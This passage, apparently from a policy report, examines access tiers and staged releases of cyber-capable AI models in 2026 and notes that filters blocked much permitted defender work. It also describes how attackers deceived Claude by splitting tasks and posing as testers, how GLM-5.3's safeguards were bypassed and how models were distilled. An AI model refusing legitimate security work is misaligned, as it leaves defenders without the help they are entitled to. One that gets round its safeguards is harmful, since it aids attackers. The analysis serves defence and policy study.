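| Narrowest access | GPT-6 Cyber, at first only for selected Red customers | Specialized Access, which Anthropic reviews together with the US government |
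| What changes between tiers | The filters in Blue, the model itself in Red | The safeguards, with the same choice of models in every tier |
| Who may apply | Individuals and organisations | Individuals for Defense only, organisations for all three |
| Evidence | Identity checks and legal attestations | Identity or business checks, plus proof of offensive work in the higher tiers |
| Account security | Hardware keys for individual accounts, approved networks by default for GPT-6 Cyber | A second login check and short-lived keys for Defense, with controls on staff, devices and networks added above that |

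In *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), Anthropic promises its most capable models in every tier, including new ones as they appear. An independent researcher with Defense Access can therefore use Mythos, though not for every purpose. Until recently, that model went mainly to selected organisations. OpenAI instead gives its top tier specially trained models. Anthropic's method makes it simple to move a customer between tiers, while OpenAI can test and restrict a particularly dangerous model separately, as it did with GPT-6 Cyber. It has also set up a Red group for defenders of critical infrastructure.

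### When the wrong people get in

In the espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025, the attackers deceived Claude into helping them. They split the attack into small tasks that looked harmless individually. They also claimed to work for legitimate security firms and told Claude that it was taking part in defensive testing. They only had to type these claims into a prompt, and Claude had no way to check them.

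Tiers make that lie harder to sustain, because the attacker now has to support it with documents and an account history. But an attacker who passes the check is more likely to get past filters that would have stopped an anonymous user. The filters are more lenient with the approved account, and a request for attack code looks like what a testing firm would send. A thief who takes over a genuine firm's account gains the same advantage.

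Hosted access did allow Anthropic to discover the campaign. The company noticed suspicious activity in mid-September 2025 and spent the next ten days working out its extent, banning accounts as it identified them. It could link tasks that looked innocent on their own, warn affected organisations and pass evidence to the authorities. The attackers had targeted roughly thirty organisations and broken into a small number of them.

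Still, Anthropic found the operation after some of the break-ins had happened. This kind of monitoring is valuable because it limits how long an attacker can continue, but it may not protect the first target. A ban also doesn't stop an attacker who uses another company's model as well, as the one Unit 42 studied did.

An approved user can also copy a model without stealing its weights. In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many questions, saves the answers, and trains its own model to give similar ones. The copy may be weaker, but it comes without the original's filters, logs and identity checks. This makes it difficult to meet Shevlane's requirement that users be unable to rebuild the system, even when the weights never leave the server.

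In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web. The technique is common and not illegal in itself, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms. Sources disagree about how much it has helped Chinese models narrow the gap with American ones. Reuters quoted one US official who said Washington considers it the main reason, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

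Someone distilling a hacking model benefits most from the answers that the public version refuses to give. Questions to Fable about exploits would mostly produce refusals, whereas a single Red Team account might yield thousands of worked examples. Developers should therefore monitor the volume of an approved account's requests as well as their content. Products that return only a patch or an alert provide less material for distillation.

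Tiers can't do much about the rest of the problem. If Zhuo and colleagues are right that hacking depends mainly on general reasoning and programming, a company could distil those abilities from a public model and add hacking skills later, without ever applying for access.

### When the right people stay out

Some of the people access tiers are meant to help still can't get what they need. By August, many defenders were facing high refusal rates across the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Anthropic warns that its filters may block some permitted work even for approved users while it adjusts them.

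The best-known case is Hugging Face's switch to an open-weight model during its July investigation. In Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*, Alex Goller of the security company Illumio says that Daybreak Blue closes this gap. He is probably right for companies that already have Blue, since the tier covers both incident response and malware analysis.

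A company that applies for access only once it is under attack may get it too late. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense applications within two days, but the intruder at Hugging Face spread through the company's systems over a weekend. On most of Anthropic's products, an administrator must also switch the access on after approval. Organisations should therefore apply before they need the help. Developers could also help, for example by keeping an emergency route open for companies that can show they are under attack.

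Small firms have a harder time getting into the higher tiers. A large firm usually has an accreditation already, but a new firm with one excellent tester may have no accreditation, no second certificate holder and less than a year of trading. Anthropic aims to decide Red Team applications within two weeks, but reviews are currently taking longer. Freelancers who apply as individuals can't get Red Team Access, so they can't use Anthropic's models for paid penetration testing. OpenAI's Daybreak Red does accept individuals, which helps independent researchers if OpenAI approves them in reasonable numbers.

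The imagined university group would have trouble knowing which tier to apply for. It writes attack tools, which is Red Team work, but Anthropic lists four kinds of applicant for that tier: in-house red teams, established testing firms, smaller testing firms and government teams. The group could apply as the university's in-house red team if the security office agreed to support it. The university would then need something like an international security certificate or a paid bug bounty programme that had run for a year. The Virginia researchers who tested PentestGPT did get approved access, but possibly under the earlier version of the programme, which had only one tier.

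Large organisations were prominent from the beginning. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) names 17 organisations that had signed up to support Trusted Access by April. Eight are banks or investment firms, including Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan Chase, and most of the others are large technology or security companies. All 17 are headquartered in the United States. These early partners may not represent later users, but such companies already had more security staff than almost anyone else.

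Defenders outside the United States depend on decisions made there for access to these capabilities. The UK's AISI got GPT-5.4-Cyber for testing, and OpenAI offered Daybreak to the government of Ukraine, whose national response team handled nearly 6,000 incidents in 2025. NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency got access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). But these were separate arrangements with well-connected institutions. A company that tests the power grid in Kenya or Brazil must go through a review involving the US government to get Specialized Access, and it may not want to describe its country's weak points to that government or the AI developer.

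The companies have responded mainly with money and indirect access. OpenAI committed $10 million in credits in February, with Socket, Semgrep, Calif and Trail of Bits among the first recipients. In September, its *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* promised $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support for people who protect essential services. Anthropic has put $35 million in credits into open-source security and is building Mythos into products that security companies sell, so that their customers can benefit without applying for access.

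Indirect access is probably better for a small hospital, which needs a working patch and has no use for a hacking model. Credits help people who qualify but can't pay. Neither helps skilled freelancers or university groups, whose problem is eligibility. They are a small share of defenders but find many flaws, and if they can't get access to the hosted models, they will use open-weight ones.

### Judging a tier system

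An outsider can't inspect the monitoring, but the published rules and figures reveal a fair amount:

- A user should be able to work out which tier a task belongs to before applying. Anthropic's program page is detailed enough for this in most cases. OpenAI's announcements give the general purpose of Blue and Red and a few examples, so applicants have to guess more.
- The developer should check at least some of the evidence itself. A registry entry or a photo ID is much stronger than a box ticked to confirm that staff have had background checks.
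- Approval for dangerous work should involve the target as well as the user. Both companies are weak here. A developer could start by asking Red customers to register the networks they plan to test, and then investigate any that belong to someone else.
- Somebody should review serious flags quickly, at weekends too, and be able to pause an account without a meeting.
- The developer should publish how many applications it rejects, how many accounts it removes, and how often it blocks permitted work. OpenAI's completion rates are useful, but they measure how much a tier unlocks and not how well it sorts people.
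- Rejected applicants need a way back. Anthropic lets them reapply after seven days and gives them any lower tier they qualify for in the meantime, which is better than a flat refusal.
- Independent testers should try to get in. They could apply with an invented company, borrow a colleague's login, or ask an approved account for things its tier forbids, and the developer should publish what worked. Banks and airports already test their staff in similar ways, and a hacking model deserves at least as much suspicion.

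## Staged release: widening access over time

A staged release controls when each group gets access, unlike access tiers, which set what each approved user may do. Staging is much easier while the model stays on the developer's servers, because publishing the weights gives everyone access at once.

### What a delay can buy

The main benefit of delaying wider access is time to fix flaws. Suppose a new model finds flaws in a web browser that earlier models missed. If the browser's maker gets the model three months before anyone else, it can fix many of those flaws before criminals have a comparable tool. Security researchers already use a similar delay for individual flaws. By convention, they keep a new flaw secret for 90 days or, if a patch comes out sooner, for about 45 days after the patch, as Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026) explains.

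Happe and colleagues point out that with a general hacking agent, there is no single vendor to warn. A staged release partly solves this problem because the developer gives the model to many vendors at once, and each looks for flaws in its own software.

A patch protects people only once they install it. Browsers usually update themselves within days, but a hospital may wait months to update a scanner. So a delay before wider release that is long enough for browser users may be far too short for hospitals.

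The developer can also watch a small group more closely than a large one. It will soon learn whether its filters block ordinary work or its agent goes outside the agreed targets, but it will learn much less about misuse. Suppose one member of the public in 1,000 would use the model for crime. A random group of 50 people has only about a 5% chance of including one, and vetted users are probably a good deal more honest. Two months without incident among 50 approved companies are therefore very weak evidence about what will happen when anyone can sign up.

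Finally, the developer can use the time to improve its safeguards, ideally on a weaker model. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it planned to try new safeguards first on an upcoming Opus model, which would be less dangerous if they failed (Anthropic, *Project Glasswing*, 2026).

The delay puts defenders outside the first group at a disadvantage. They face the same attackers as before without the best available tool, and some compete with companies that have it.

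### Planning the stages

Before the release, the developer should write down who will get access first, what evidence would justify admitting more people, when it will next decide whether to admit them, and how it will stop the rollout if something goes wrong.

The first group should consist of organisations whose fixes protect many other people, such as the makers of operating systems. These may not be the customers who would pay most. When Anthropic added about 150 organisations in June 2026, it estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). The first group should also include a few outside testers whose job is to misuse the model.

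The evidence for widening access has to be specific enough that the developer could fail to get it. For a hacking model, the developer might require that users have installed fixes for 60% of the serious flaws found so far, that outside testers have not found a general way around the filters, and that staff have explained every serious alert. The developer should also say what would make it widen access early. For example, if an equally capable model becomes free to download, criminals no longer need this one, and the restriction mostly hurts defenders.

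A review date keeps a temporary restriction from becoming permanent through neglect. The developer should decide beforehand what happens if the date passes without a decision, and the safer default is usually to stay at the current stage. Someone who isn't responsible for sales should have a say in the decision, since a competitor's launch will create pressure to widen access whether or not the evidence is available.

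To be able to stop a staged release, the developer needs contracts that let it end access quickly and a technical way to cut off one group without affecting the others. Stopping never completely reverses the release, even with hosted access, because a customer who has saved a working exploit still has it after losing the account.

The university group can use a simple version of this procedure for its harness. It might give copies to three other laboratories and a national incident response team, wait 90 days, test the harness with any models released in the meantime, and then decide whether to publish. If the results look bad, the group can stop giving out copies.

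### GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI ran the best-known early staged release with GPT-2, a model that could write passable English. The company worried that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam, so it published the model's weights in stages, from the smallest version to the largest. The version with 124 million parameters came out in February 2019, followed by 355 million in May, 774 million in August, and the full 1.5 billion in November. Anyone could download each version once it was published, so OpenAI controlled how capable a model the public had but not who could use it.

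During those nine months, OpenAI worked with outside researchers to study misuse and ways to detect machine-written text. Irene Solaiman, who later ranked forms of release from closed to open, was lead author on its report about the process. By November, OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse. This result is consistent with critics' claim that OpenAI had exaggerated the danger, but also with the view that the delay gave people time to prepare.

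The staged release of GPT-2 showed how little control one developer has over when a model becomes available. In August 2019, more than two months before OpenAI published the full-size model, two researchers from Brown University published their own copy, which they had trained with about $50,000 of cloud computing.

### Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026

Mythos Preview went to a much smaller group than GPT-2 did. Anthropic gave it to 11 partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software. News reports usually give the total as about 40, but Anthropic later said it was roughly 50.

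| 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| April | 7th: Mythos Preview for the first partners | 14th: GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted security companies, organisations and researchers |
| May | | GPT-5.5-Cyber for defenders of critical infrastructure |
| June | 2nd: about 150 more organisations. 12th: Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline. 26th: Mythos 5 back for a small group | 22nd: a more permissive GPT-5.5-Cyber. 26th: GPT-5.6 Sol for about 20 customers |
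| July | | Wider release of GPT-5.6 Sol |
| August | 21st: Mythos 5 scans customers' code, without direct access | Astra delayed, GPT-5.6-Cyber for vetted defenders |
| October | 6th: three access tiers, all including Mythos | |
| November | 30th: Mythos 5.2 for verified US public-sector teams | 5th: GPT-6 Cyber for selected customers |

Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden vulnerabilities* (2026) describes the latest of these steps, which gives government security teams access through a separate Amazon cloud. Shao reports that OpenAI planned to extend GPT-6 Cyber to all Daybreak Red customers within weeks.

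At first, Anthropic restricted the whole model to organisations it had chosen, while OpenAI published a filtered version of each model and invited people to apply for a more permissive one. In April, OpenAI planned to extend the permissive version to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams. Axios quoted an OpenAI researcher, Fouad Matin, who said that nobody should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity. But any company that admits some people before others picks winners to some degree, as OpenAI itself did with GPT-6 Cyber. By then Anthropic had opened its tiers to applicants, so the two companies' policies had become fairly similar.

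OpenAI also widened access by letting existing users do more, without necessarily adding account holders. Approved organisations had mostly used its cyber models on systems they owned or had permission to test. In June, security vendors in a new partner programme could start using GPT-5.5 in the products and services they sell, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model*.

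OpenAI's delay of its Astra model is the clearest case in this record of a test result changing a release schedule. Axios reported in August that the company had postponed the release after the model reached critical hacking ability in safety testing.

It is harder to tell what evidence led Anthropic to widen access. On 2 June, it said that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had safeguards strong enough for a general release of a Mythos-class model. By 12 June, it had launched Fable 5 to the public. Anthropic says it and outside testers spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards in the preceding weeks, and the results may well have been good. But it had not published a standard those results had to meet, so outsiders could not check whether the model had passed or the company had become more confident.

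### Fixes made during the restricted period

Firefox provides some of the best evidence that early access led to fixes. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April. Its *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* attributes 271 to Mythos Preview's work on Firefox 150 and 41 to outside reports. The other 111 came in roughly equal parts from further work with Mythos, from other AI models, and from techniques such as fuzzing, which feeds a program large amounts of odd input to make it crash. Mythos Preview therefore found about 308 of the bugs, or 73%.

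Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 bugs as high severity, meaning normal behaviour such as visiting a web page could trigger them. Mozilla doesn't usually check whether an attacker could exploit such a bug, and in most cases one bug is not enough to take over the browser.

Mozilla had also made progress before it got the restricted model, fixing 60 to 70 security bugs a month in February and March 2026, about three times its 2025 average. It was then building a system to find bugs, discard duplicates and track each fix, and it tried the system with a public model, Claude Opus 4.6. When Mythos Preview arrived, Mozilla could swap it in. The fixes still took many people's time, and more than 100 contributed code.

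Volunteer projects had a much harder time. Anthropic used Mythos Preview to scan over 1,000 open-source projects, and the model flagged 6,202 possible flaws that it rated high or critical severity. Reviewers, mostly at outside security firms, checked 1,752 of these and confirmed that 1,587 were real, though only 1,094 were as serious as the model had rated them. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the projects' maintainers, who had patched 75 of them. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

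Security expert Bruce Schneier found these results suspicious. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), on his blog Schneier on Security, he complained that almost none of the flaws had patches and that Anthropic was asking people to trust figures it would not explain. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws.

Anthropic had said the number was low because many reports were still within the 90-day window, some projects patch flaws without announcing it, and maintainers were overloaded. These reasons are plausible, and publishing details of unpatched flaws would help attackers. But the need for secrecy ends once users have a patch, so Anthropic should eventually be able to answer most of Schneier's complaint. Its later figures don't yet do so because they cover flaws found rather than flaws fixed. A subset of the organisations with early access reported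 at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July.

The most useful figure for judging a delay would be the share of known serious flaws for which most users have installed a fix, but neither Anthropic nor Mozilla gives it. Public counts of security advisories are a poor substitute. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026) explain in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* that Mozilla used to group many internally found memory bugs under one entry in the CVE list and now publishes an advisory for each. Its count would rise even if the number of bugs stayed the same.

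### How soon others caught up

Security experts doubted from the start that the restrictions would last long. Axios' *Scoop: OpenAI plans new product for cybersecurity use*, published the same week as the Mythos announcement, reported that Wendi Whitmore of Palo Alto Networks expected a similar model to be in circulation within weeks or months. Researchers at the security company AISLE found that widely available models could already find some of the same flaws. AISLE's chief executive, Stanislav Fort, thought a restricted release made more sense if the worry was exploit writing rather than bug finding. The distinction matters because withholding a model can't delay the misuse of abilities the public already has.

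OpenAI caught up with Mythos Preview on one important test within about a month. The test, run by the UK's AISI, simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network, and no model had completed it before Mythos. Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 runs and GPT-5.5 in 2 of 10, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders*, though with so few runs the difference could easily be chance. But OpenAI hosted GPT-5.5 behind filters, so criminals couldn't use it freely and defenders kept some of their head start.

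An open-weight model further shortened that head start. The Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, 129 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Z.ai also began with a limited release to trusted partners, as *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) reports, but the model soon became widely available. On 29 September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models like Mythos Preview "have now arrived". Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests. In June, Anthropic had expected many companies to have such models within 6 to 12 months, so at least one arrived sooner than expected.

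How close GLM-5.3 is to Mythos Preview depends on the test. Anthropic found that it came close in exploit tests (Abdullahi, 2026, *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests*). SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) reports that it beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, which uses real software flaws, but did worse on other security tests. Its lead over Fable may partly reflect Fable's refusal to do most hacking work. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once in tests by Irregular, which also hosted some of Anthropic's exercises. This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, but it was behind those of the leading models.

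*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Barry for the research group Epoch AI, combines several tests into one index. On that index, GLM-5.3 matches the scores of the best closed models from six or seven months earlier. If the same gap applied to Mythos Preview, an open model would have matched it in October or November. Together, these results suggest that Anthropic's restrictions kept strangers from getting comparable ability for roughly four to seven months. A lot of software can be fixed in that time, but organisations that update once a year need longer.

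Finding and patching flaws early can also help attackers. Firefox's code is public, so an attacker can read a fix before most users have received it. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) had GLM-5.3 act as the attacker. The model used upcoming fixes to find flaws in the current version, then built a web page that stole a file from any visitor's computer. This worked against all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours.

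The low price does not include preparation. Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 in total on the Firefox work, including building a realistic test environment. Spending a similar sum on Chrome did not produce a successful attack. To attack the most recent Firefox versions, the model also needed a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla has since fixed. Still, one attacker could do the preparation and share it with many others.

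Firefox and Chrome now release updates every week. A published fix could still take several days to reach users, which is longer than GLM-5.3 needed. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to release. In a staged release, the developer therefore shouldn't consider a flaw fixed when the patch appears in public code.

### An invented example with 1,000 flaws

In this example with invented numbers, defenders get early access to a new model and find 1,000 flaws on the first day. Fixes for 4 flaws reach users each day, or for 8 if the defenders hire more people. After 30, 90 or 180 days, a rival publishes a model that criminals can use freely, and it finds all the same flaws. The number still open then is 1,000 minus the daily rate times the number of days, or zero if the result is negative.

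| Rival catches up after | Flaws still open at 4 a day | Flaws still open at 8 a day |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 880 | 760 |
| 90 days | 640 | 280 |
| 180 days | 280 | 0 |

Doubling the rate of fixes helps as much as doubling the delay. Of 1,000 flaws, 280 remain whether defenders fix 8 a day for 90 days or 4 a day for 180. A developer cannot control when its rivals catch up, but it can pay for patching, so credits and staff for overloaded maintainers may do more good than another month of delay. Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3 were announced 129 days apart. In that time, defenders fixing 4 flaws a day would still have 484 left, while those fixing 8 a day would have none.

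Users are more exposed when defenders publish fixes faster than users install them. Suppose that after 30 days defenders have published 500 fixes, but users have installed only 120. Attackers can study the other 380 to learn where the flaws are, and they may not need a model as good as the restricted one to do it.

Real delays are probably more useful than the table suggests, because defenders can fix the most dangerous flaws first and a rival model may miss some flaws. If it finds only 60% of them, attackers can use it to exploit 384 of the 640 still open after 90 days. But programmers also add new flaws during the delay as they write more code.

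### Stages set by the US government

In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a framework for the federal government to review the national security risks of advanced AI models for up to 30 days before release. Participation was voluntary, and the framework was still incomplete on 26 June, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). Thirty days may be long enough to test a model, but in the example above it is enough to fix only 12% to 24% of the flaws.

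The government also used a much stronger power that month. On 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive, a type of order that normally keeps sensitive technology from leaving the country. It barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, even if they were inside the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company responded by switching off both models for everyone.

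The letter cited national security authorities without giving details. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic says it understands the reason to be that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way to get around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic describes the method as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The demonstration found a few minor flaws that were already known, and Anthropic says other public models could find them without a jailbreak. It also argues that no company can prevent every narrow jailbreak, so applying this standard generally would stop nearly all new releases.

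Anthropic had an obvious interest in this argument, but outside experts agreed with much of it. Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief now at an AI security company, reviewed Amazon's analysis of the research on Fable. He found that Fable posed no risk beyond those of other public models, including Chinese ones, and said that almost nobody in the industry believed the action had a factual basis, according to ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026). Amazon is Anthropic's main cloud provider and financial backer, so its analysis was not entirely independent either.

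The officials' side is harder to assess because they said little in public. Concern had grown since Anthropic warned in April that Mythos could help malicious hackers. David Sacks, who co-leads the president's council of technology advisers, said Anthropic's chief executive had come to Washington and "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon". Sacks thought this had alarmed people but had some truth in it. That is a reason to be careful with Mythos-class models in general, but it doesn't explain why a jailbreak that found minor known flaws justified taking Fable away from everyone.

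On 26 June, the government let Anthropic return Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Fable, which Anthropic had presented as the safer version, stayed offline. This order makes some sense, though critics found it backwards. The organisations given Mythos were vetted and already had permission to do dangerous work, so a jailbreak hardly matters in their case. Fable was for the general public, and its safety depended on its filters.

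The same day, OpenAI said that it was limiting access to GPT-5.6 Sol at the administration's request. Only about 20 customers, all approved by the government, could use it at first. OpenAI did not name them and said that this kind of process should not become the long-term default. It also gave its own reasons for a phased release, including uncertainty about what the model could do when combined with other tools. OpenAI released the model more widely in July.

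Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, objected that the administration was deciding company by company who got the newest model, with "No law. No process. No oversight." Anthropic, whose complaint was narrower, accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases but wants a transparent process, set out in law and based on technical facts.

These complaints are persuasive when one compares the directive with a well-planned staged release. In its account, Anthropic mentions no review date and no evidence that would restore access, so the company could not know what to fix or how long its customers would wait. A government may sometimes have to act before it can explain why, particularly if the explanation would teach people the jailbreak. Even then, it could give the developer the technical details privately and set a date for the next decision. It also needs a reason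 to believe that other models don't already offer the same ability, because otherwise the restriction takes a tool from defenders without stopping attackers, who can use another model.

### The EU code of practice

The European Union leaves the choice of stages largely to companies. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, and companies can sign it to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The safety and security chapter, which applies to the most advanced models, lists staged access as one example of a safety measure, along with others such as filtering training data and monitoring a model's inputs and outputs. A developer could limit access to vetted users, widen it gradually based on monitoring after release, or withhold the weights at first.

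The code requires signatories to assess a model's serious risks and decide whether they are acceptable before going ahead. It doesn't specify who must get access first, set a minimum delay or require government approval each time access widens. A signatory could therefore release a hacking model to everyone on the first day if it could justify its judgement that its other safeguards were good enough.
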